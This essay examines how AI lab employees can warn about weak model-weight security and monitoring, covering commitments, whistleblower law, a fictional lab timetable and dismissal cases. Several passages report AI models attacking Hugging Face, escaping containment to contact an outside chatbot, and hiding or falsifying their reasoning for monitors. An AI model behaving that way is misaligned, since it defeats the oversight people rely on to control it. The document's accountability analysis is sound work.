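A commitment shows that the report existed when the digest appeared and hasn't changed since, but not that the report is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that their sealed files could even be empty. A dishonest author could also seal several contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so it helps to know how many digests the author published.

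Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of digests for the flaws it finds, and the ledger shows the limits of digests as proof of both date and truth. It dates each commitment, but Anthropic explains that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the digest, so readers have to trust Anthropic about the earlier date. An employee should post a digest where another party controls the dates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, out of 37,966. It also found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning tool. VulnCheck is a critic of the project, but anyone who reports flaws on this scale should expect withdrawals and rejections.

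The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring could have sealed copies of their emails before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Opening the copies afterwards would have shown exactly what the employees had predicted. The digest would not have proved that the executives received the emails. To prove that too, an employee could include the digest in the message and ask the recipient to acknowledge it.

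### A full version and a public version

Opening a sealed report to everyone would publish the details that the employee wanted to keep from thieves. The employee could instead open it only for the regulator or institute examining the case. The employee could also seal each part of the report separately, with its own random number. The regulator would then receive every part, while the public would see only the parts that are safe to publish. Readers could still check that those parts belonged to the original report.

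If a warning is about poor security for model weights, the public parts could give the lab's name, the general kind of weakness, the dates of the warnings and the lab's reply. The names of systems, the gaps in the logs and the people with access would stay confidential. Writing the public parts as a separate summary is probably safer than blacking out lines in the full report, because the words around a blacked-out line can suggest what it hides, especially to someone who already knows a little about the lab.

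### Two public warnings from late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was leaving his research job at Anthropic. He had worked there and, before that, at OpenAI for three years in all. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

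Coxon named the companies and described the danger as extreme, but he didn't report a particular weakness and apparently had none to report. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

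Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few whistleblowers get such strong support from a senior colleague still at the company. But neither named a measure that Anthropic had failed to take, so outsiders learned of nothing specific they could ask the company to fix.

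Coxon's warning still suited its purpose. He was objecting to the race between companies, which no security team can repair, and his audience included people who could change the rules. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's posts also contained nothing a thief could use. Someone who knows that no one reads a lab's access logs needs to give a different kind of notice, because a general warning about the industry wouldn't reveal that problem to the people who could fix it.

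The second warning came from a larger group. On 24 November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

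The article is more specific than Coxon's warning, since it identifies containment and monitoring as the problem and describes some of the behaviour. The number of sources also makes it harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. But it doesn't specify which models or tests were involved, which controls had failed, or how many employees "many" meant. Those omissions protect the sources and avoid describing a way around the controls, though they also leave readers unable to check the claims.

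The article included no accusation that either company had missed a particular warning or deadline, so both could answer in equally general terms. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson disputed the main claim in the replies Mills reports.

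An entry on Project Zero's public list is much shorter than either warning but more useful in one respect, because it gives the date the vendor learned of the problem and the date its deadline expires. An employee can include the same dates in a public notice without describing the weakness.

### Two sentences about one weakness

Suppose a lab has promised to limit access to its weights but has not done so. An employee who has already tried the confidential routes might publish this:

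> On 3 March, employees told the lab's head of security in writing that its protection of model weights falls short of its own published standard. By 1 June, the lab had not set a date to fix this.

A journalist can ask the head of security whether the message arrived. A customer can read the standard and ask whether the lab meets it. If the lab says it does, a regulator can send someone to check. The notice would be stronger if an outside evaluator had examined the evidence and rated the problem as serious. That rating would also address Schneier's complaint about alerts without a severity. A thief would learn from the notice that the lab is weaker than it claims, which might make the lab a more tempting target, but would not learn how to get in.

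The other sentence describes the same weakness in a way that would help a thief. The blanks stand for details that only an insider would know:

> Anyone in [team] can copy the weights from [system] without a second approval, and nobody reads [log] until [day].

If an employee published the details of a weakness before it was fixed, managers would probably respond faster, because they would have to fix it within hours. But each detail would save a thief a risky search, and the thief might exploit the weakness before the managers fixed it.

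Some facts are harder to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. An employee could disclose that more than a thousand people can copy the weights without naming a team or system, and the lab would find it difficult to call that figure theoretical. But a spy agency would also learn that it has more than a thousand people to try to recruit. The employee could give the number to the regulator first and publish it after the lab has reduced how many people have access. Publishing it then would still show how long the lab had left the weights exposed.

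## Legal protection and retaliation

A public notice that gives only dates and the promise the lab broke is of little use to a thief, but the lab could still fire or sue the employee who wrote it. People who report software flaws used to face similar risks. Many now have a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects someone who reports in good faith from being sued, prosecuted or punished.

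### How outside researchers gained protection

Testing someone else's computer for flaws can look like breaking into it. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes access without authorisation, and for a long time it was unclear whether well-meaning researchers counted as authorised. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which worried Niels Ferguson in 2001, added a second legal risk.

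Vendors reduced both risks by making promises in their disclosure policies. In March 2018 the file-storage company Dropbox promised not to sue researchers who followed its policy or broke it only by accident. It also promised to treat their research as authorised under the hacking law, not to use the copyright law against them, and to make clear that they had followed the policy if someone else took them to court. Dropbox invited other companies to copy the wording, and promises like these are now common.

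A vendor's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but in May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owners doesn't qualify. The protection is fairly weak because the department can change its policy, and states and private companies don't have to follow it.

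Newer AI laws have not added to this protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten state bills that cover the most capable models, including four bills that had become law. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised research that uses these models.

These protections would do little for a lab employee. Employees usually learn of a weakness through access the lab has granted, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that misusing access one already has is not a crime under the hacking law. They have more reason to fear losing their job and shares or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected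 violation of law. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, and it doesn't stop a lab from firing the employee.

### Michael Lynn and the Cisco flaw

Michael Lynn's case shows how much depends on who employs the finder. In 2005 Lynn worked for ISS, a security company. He had found a way to run his own code on Cisco routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Many people had assumed that an attacker could at most crash a router. ISS told Cisco, which fixed the underlying flaw that April without drawing attention to how serious it was.

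Lynn was due to present his work at the Black Hat conference. ISS at first supported the talk, but then it and Cisco agreed to withdraw it, and workers cut the pages about it out of the printed conference book. On 27 July Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. He showed that the attack worked but left out the code that others would need to repeat it. Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference's organisers the same day, claiming that he had revealed confidential information obtained by taking apart Cisco's software. A day later Lynn settled by accepting a permanent court order that barred him from discussing the material further. Cisco published an advisory about the flaw on 29 July.

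If Cisco had offered a safe harbour, it might have protected Lynn from legal action by Cisco, but it could not have released him from his obligations to his employer, ISS. Resigning did not release him either, since a confidentiality agreement normally continues after the job ends. An AI insider is in a worse position because the employer and the vendor are the same company. Lynn also had a stronger reason to publish than most AI insiders would have, because a fix already existed and router owners needed to know why they should install it.

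### What California's SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others have probably met them since.

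Weak security for model weights can fall under the law in two ways, one of which depends on the lab's own promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and staff. A lab that ignores its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, breaks the law. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened may report it to the authorities. But the statute sets no minimum level of security, so a lab that promises little and keeps its promises does not violate it.

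The other way is to report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a lab stores a model, which seems to cover badly guarded weights. But the danger must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also escape its developer's or user's control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

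An employee therefore has to guess what a thief would do with the model. The employee's report could qualify if the thief might use the model to make a biological weapon, but not if the thief would direct it in a cyberattack, however much damage the attack did. The theft alone doesn't qualify either, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion.

Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. LawAI thinks the definition might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. It generally excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing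 who is eligible.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists who may receive a covered employee's report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list the press, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR.

The law gives employees who suffer retaliation meaningful help in court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with $500 million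 in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost it much more.

The law also keeps reports fairly confidential. The public can't obtain them through a records request, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to the lab's cybersecurity before passing one to another part of government. From January 2027 the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of the reports, which must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no law, so a report of a catastrophic risk might protect the employee without getting the weakness fixed.

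### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the directive to breaches of that act since 2 August 2026.

The AI Act covers weight security more directly than SB 53 does. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab that lets hundreds of people copy the weights unsupervised could breach that duty regardless of the commitments in its own framework, and an employee reporting the breach would not need to predict 50 deaths. The duty applies to providers that place such models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers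 a model that a lab uses only internally.

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee can report to the company or go straight to an outside authority. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues and relatives whom the employer could punish at work. If an employer penalizes someone after they report, it has to prove that it had justified grounds. National courts apply the directive through national laws. An engineer employed in San Francisco might struggle to use those laws against an American employer, but staff at a lab's European offices have a much better chance.

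Unlike the American laws, the directive protects some people who go public. Article 15 allows this if the person has already reported to an outside authority, directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also allows immediate publication if the person has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The person may also publish at once if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance if the authority may be colluding with the company.

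The theft of model weights is irreversible damage, so an employee might argue that poor weight security justifies going public immediately. But Article 21 of the directive lifts confidentiality obligations only for people who had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A brief notice with dates is enough to reveal it, so the directive supports publishing one much more strongly than publishing a description of how to access the weights.

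### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the only one of these measures that explicitly covers AI security vulnerabilities. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any security lapse that could let someone acquire, by theft or other means, AI technology roughly as capable as the best available at the time. An employee who reasonably believed such a lapse existed wouldn't have to show that the lab had broken a law or that anyone might die.

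The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reported to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to someone at the company with the authority to act. An employer that retaliated would have to give the person their job back, pay twice the lost wages and cover other losses. No contract could waive these rights.

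The bill might help someone in the position Leopold Aschenbrenner was in at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo on the need to protect model weights from espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He later lost his job, and OpenAI has denied that his security concerns were the reason. Under the bill, the memo would probably count as a protected report if it described an actual lapse, but Aschenbrenner would still have had to connect it to his dismissal.

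Poor monitoring would be harder to report because it would fall under a separate clause of the bill, on a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that employees would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defence. They write for two groups that support AI whistleblowers, but their objection follows from the bill's wording. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring might meet the test, since the reported reply put the release schedule first. Their protection under existing law is uncertain because most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct.

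Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and AI insiders can't yet rely on either version.

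| | SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force?** | Yes | Yes, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | No |
| **Is weak weight security covered?** | If the lab breaks its own framework, or the danger is catastrophic | Yes, for models with systemic risk on the EU market | Yes, explicitly |
| **Who may receive the report?** | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | The company, national authorities, the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
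| **Is going public covered?** | No | Yes, under conditions | No |

### Waiting periods in the law

The conditions in the EU directive work somewhat like a disclosure deadline. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days, and then has three months to say what it has done or plans to do. An outside authority also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

The directive requires a report to an outside authority before an employee can rely on a missed deadline to go public, so the common summary of it as a right to go public after three months is too simple. Suppose an employee tells the lab on 1 March and the lab acknowledges the report on 8 March. The lab then has until 8 June to answer. If it does nothing and the employee reports to an authority that day, the authority would have until about mid-September, or mid-December in a justified case. By going to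 the authority on 1 March, either directly or at the same time as the lab, the employee could shorten the total wait to about three months, or six in a justified case.

A missed deadline matters only if nobody has taken appropriate action. A reply alone is not enough, but a lab that had cut access to the weights and was rebuilding its controls would have a good argument that it had taken such action. Project Zero's deadlines are stricter because it publishes on the fixed day even if the vendor is working hard on the repair.

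American securities law also has a waiting period, but it determines when some employees can claim a whistleblower award. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected. Compliance officers and internal auditors normally can't claim an award for what they learn through their work, because finding misconduct is already their job. One exception applies once 120 days have passed since they gave the information to their supervisor, the chief compliance officer, the chief legal officer or the audit committee. The SEC first paid an award to someone in such a role in 2014, after their company had failed to act for 120 days.

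This rule works much like an escalation deadline. The company gets a fixed time to deal with the problem, after which the employee has a financial reason to tell a regulator in confidence. But the 120 days affect only the award. The employee may tell the SEC at any time, and waiting never gives them a right to tell the public. The rule also covers only violations of securities law, so poor security for model weights would qualify only if, for example, a lab had lied to investors about it.

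SB 53 has no waiting period before an employee can report to the attorney general. Large labs must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal way to report violations and catastrophic dangers. The lab must update the person who reported every month on its investigation, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. A report about poor weight security that meets the law's conditions should therefore reach the board within about three months, even if the managers who read it first would prefer to ignore it.

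A lab that misses a monthly update has broken a rule, but the weakness stays secret and there is no deadline for fixing it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. On 9 October OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

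Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its findings on 26 August. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details.

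The other two gave different accounts. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

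On 8 October the fired researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that it was addressed to three of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site that had published an article on the subject. They also denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

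Much of the letter is about the staff who remained. The three feared that the abrupt dismissals and how OpenAI had explained them were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that the company might use the case to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access. They urged it to keep its promise to place independent safety assessors inside the company. OpenAI began a limited version of that programme in November.

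OpenAI has not said publicly what information each person mishandled, which rules they broke, or whether they gave METR more than it was supposed to receive. It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, so Korbak's account of what he heard in the meeting remains unconfirmed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company has punished other employees for similar conduct. Each side's account could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against someone who has annoyed its managers.

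The dispute shows a gap in the law whichever side is right. SB 53's list of recipients for safety reports doesn't include evaluators, and the proposed federal act doesn't mention them either. Gitau and colleagues point out that the act also doesn't clearly protect an evaluator's own staff, because they don't work for the lab. Someone who finds a software vulnerability can send details to CERT/CC without asking the vendor, but a lab employee who speaks to an evaluator needs the lab's permission. If the permission is vague, the lab may decide afterwards that the employee exceeded it. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better, particularly if it let staff report a suspected safety failure without a manager's approval.

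### The employers' case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to punish some disclosures, because an employee who carelessly shares details about how model weights are secured can do irreversible harm, even if they meant to prevent harm. A company can't wait until its weights are stolen to enforce its rules. SB 53 partly reflects this concern by letting developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

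Confidentiality can also help safety work. If engineers expect leaks to the press, they will describe their own mistakes less freely and may stop writing down doubts that a journalist could quote. Employees who see only part of the company may misjudge a risk that another team has already reduced. OpenAI said of the dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust," which would be true of any company with secrets that a foreign intelligence service wants.

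Labs can also argue that they offer other ways to raise concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that when current and former employees asked for a right to warn the public in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The strength of that argument depends on how well such channels work, and the employees who warned about monitoring achieved little by writing to executives.

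These arguments justify keeping technical details from the public much better than they justify keeping a weakness from a regulator, who can receive the report in confidence. They also don't explain why a confidentiality agreement should cover the date on which an employee warned a manager. Some unenforceable agreements still do harm, because an employee who isn't sure of their rights may say nothing. SEC Rule 21F-17 deals with this by forbidding companies to impede reports to the SEC, including through confidentiality agreements. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies.

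### Whether an insider's threat can be believed

Schneier thought that private reporting works only while the vendor fears publication. A vendor can believe an outside researcher's threat to publish partly because the researcher risks little by doing so. Project Zero's staff keep their jobs when they publish a flaw, and the vendor may have promised not to sue.

An AI insider can lose a great deal through retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median yearly pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000, roughly half of it in shares or similar rights. After several years there, an employee could have far more than a year's salary tied up in the company. It is unclear whether the proposed federal act's double back pay would include shares the employee had not yet received. Employees on work visas could also lose the right to stay in the country. Managers know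 this, so they may not believe an employee who says they will publish on a certain date.

US law weakens the threat further, because an employee who carries it out generally loses the protection that a confidential report would have kept. Announcing the plan may also give the lab grounds to dismiss the employee before the disclosure date. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when an earlier report has failed, when danger is imminent, or when reporting would be futile. Their proposal resembles the EU rule, except that an internal report alone could be enough. It would make the threat more believable because the employee would risk less by carrying it out, but a responsible employee still wouldn't want to publish the route to the weights.

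An employee covered by the EU directive is in a position closer to an outside researcher's. They can report to the AI Office and tell the lab that the law may let them speak publicly if nobody takes appropriate action by the deadline. The lab has reason to take this seriously, though it might hope a court would later find its response appropriate.

A threat to go to a regulator is more believable almost everywhere than a threat to go public. Under SB 53, a qualifying employee can report to the attorney general on the first day, so giving the lab 30 days to respond is voluntary, and the employee can stop waiting at any time. Reporting to a regulator doesn't help thieves, and the law protects the employee who does it. The employee also doesn't have to announce the date. If the lab seems likely to retaliate, filing the report before telling managers is safer, because a dismissal is easier to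 challenge if it comes after the report.

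## A warning about weak weight security, worked through step by step

An employee who is allowed to report to a regulator on the first day still has to decide how long to give the lab. A deadline of 30 or 90 days makes sense only if the lab can do something useful in that time, and some weaknesses in weight security take much longer to fix.

### How long the repairs take

In its 2024 report, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. To reach a level, a lab needs all the measures from the levels below it, plus new ones.

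| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access logs, a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person |
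| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing theft by staff. SL2 offers no defence against insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

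A lab can probably start requiring a second person's approval within days. SL4 may require the lab to change how its data centres are set up, and RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because the equipment did not exist. Some of the work could take years. RAND advised labs that needed to climb several levels in a few years to start the slowest measures while still finishing the easier ones.

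People have since begun to prepare for SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is the first revision of a security standard for AI data centres based on RAND's definition. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes a task force that aims to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The speaker also says that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

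Labs don't seem to publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The same speaker offers a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere." Labs do publish more general commitments, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers security risk management and incident response. An employee can compare a lab's practice with a written promise more easily than with a RAND level, because experts disagree about what the higher levels require. Some experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

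The curl project fixed its 2023 flaw in eleven days by changing code. A lab that falls short of its promises may have one problem it can fix in an afternoon and another that requires new buildings. A single deadline would give the lab too much time for the first problem and too little for the second.

### Exceptions for slow repairs in software

Security researchers also find flaws that nobody can fix in 90 days. Project Zero allowed extra time for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Silvanovich says such exceptions are rare but that the team will keep making them. She also urges vendors to plan for a serious flaw becoming public at short notice, since an attacker may find it first. A vendor can protect users without a patch, for instance by temporarily disabling the flawed part of the program.

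Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In those cases it agrees on a timetable with the vendor instead of applying its usual 30 or 45 days.

Rebuilding how a lab stores its weights is much like replacing a processor, so a lab could fairly ask for similar treatment. But an agreed timetable can turn into an indefinite delay, as Andrew Harris found at Microsoft. An employee can guard against this by setting a short deadline for reducing the danger and another for producing a dated plan, then using the plan's own dates for the rest. The lab gets more time for the slow work only if it finishes the quicker steps first.

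### Reducing the danger before the repair is finished

The quickest way to protect weights is usually to let fewer people copy them. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a steep cut unnecessary or impractical. A lab can also delete spare copies, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy, and check old access logs for signs of theft.

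The lab can also limit how fast data leaves the system. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about two and a quarter hours. At one megabit per second, this would take 93 days, which gives the lab far more time to notice. RAND includes hardware limits of this kind at SL4, but its experts disagreed about them as well. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping theft.

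A lab can also stop the risky work altogether. OpenAI did this twice in 2026 because of weaknesses in how it contained its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The company immediately halted research runs that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a narrower, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delay.

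The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

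The pause lasted until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI used the time to investigate the cause and block the route in two independent layers. It had not promised a restart date, and said in a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety case in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

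Eleven days were enough to close the gap but not to finish the wider repair. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it is still trying to shorten that delay. A lab with weak weight security could also close the immediate gap first, then continue with the wider repair.

The example has limits. OpenAI paused after it had detected an escape, not when the two employees warned about poor monitoring earlier in the year. Stopping training also doesn't by itself protect weights already in storage. It helps mainly because fewer people need the weights during a pause, so the lab can remove their access with less disruption.

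### An engineer finds a broken promise

Suppose an engineer named Ines looks after storage at Tarn, a fictional Californian lab large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply. Tarn's published safety framework promises that no more than 50 people can copy the model weights, that each copy needs a second person's approval, and that staff use the weights only through software that prevents copying. On 3 March 2027, Ines discovers that 600 people can copy the weights, that someone turned off the approval check the previous autumn to speed up work, and that nobody has built the software. Tarn could fix the first two problems in days, but building the software would take 18 months.

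The table gives a timetable that Ines could follow. An "adaptation" is a step that neither CVD nor the law yet provides for.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March (day 0) | Ines reports the problem privately to the head of security | Established CVD practice |
| 10 March (day 7) | Tarn must have acknowledged the report | Established CVD practice |
| 17 March (day 14) | Tarn must have reduced the immediate danger | Adaptation |
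| 2 April (day 30) | If there is no dated repair plan, Ines reports to the authorities in confidence | Existing law allows the report; the deadline is an adaptation |
| 2 May (day 60) | A government AI institute rates the severity, and the attorney general demands a plan | Adaptation |
| 1 June (day 90) | If there is still no plan, the institute publishes a notice without technical details | Adaptation |

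In her report, Ines compares each promise with what she found and explains where another engineer can check her findings. She does not copy any weights as proof, because that would look like theft and create another copy to protect. She suggests an interim measure and asks for the report to go to the board's safety committee, because managers can otherwise reject good advice without the directors hearing of it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

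The head of security replies on 8 March and agrees with the facts. On 17 March Tarn cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 600 to 150. It leaves the approval check off because turning it on would slow a training run, and it sets no date for anything else. The danger is lower, but Tarn has broken all three promises and has no plan to keep them.

On 2 April Ines therefore goes to the attorney general, who has clear grounds to act because Tarn has broken its own framework. Ines gives the technical evidence to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which probably counts as a federal authority under SB 53.

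The institute confirms that the weakness is serious. The attorney general asks Tarn for a plan without needing to learn which systems are exposed. By 1 June Tarn has still not set a date, so the institute publishes its severity rating and two sentences, the first on when Tarn learned that it was breaking its framework and the second on Tarn's lack of a date for complying.

SB 53 would not protect Ines if she published the notice herself, and no American institute currently has the job of publishing such notices. A lab could create its own route. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, with the company's safety advisory group deciding if people disagree. It is less clear whether this covers a weakness that has not yet caused an incident. An employee in Europe might have legal protection for publishing, but in this timetable would have to wait until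 the authority's deadline passes in about early July.

Tarn's customers start asking questions, and the attorney general can now cite a public record. By 1 July, 50 people can copy the weights, each copy needs approval, and Tarn has a dated plan for the software. This ending is hopeful, and a real lab might resist longer.

### If the details go out on day 90

Suppose instead that Ines has arranged for her full report to appear automatically on 1 June unless Tarn has repaired everything. The threat might persuade managers to fix the two quick problems early, but Tarn can't avoid publication, because it has 90 days and the software alone will take 18 months, until September 2028.

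Some invented numbers allow a comparison. Suppose that the chance of theft is 1% a month when Ines makes her report, 0.5% once Tarn has cut access to 150 people, and 0.1% once it has fixed both quick problems. If the confidential route works, Tarn spends half a month at the first rate, three and a half months at the second and 14 at the third. The chance of theft within 18 months is then

1 − 0.99^0.5 × 0.995^3.5 × 0.999^14 ≈ 3.6%.

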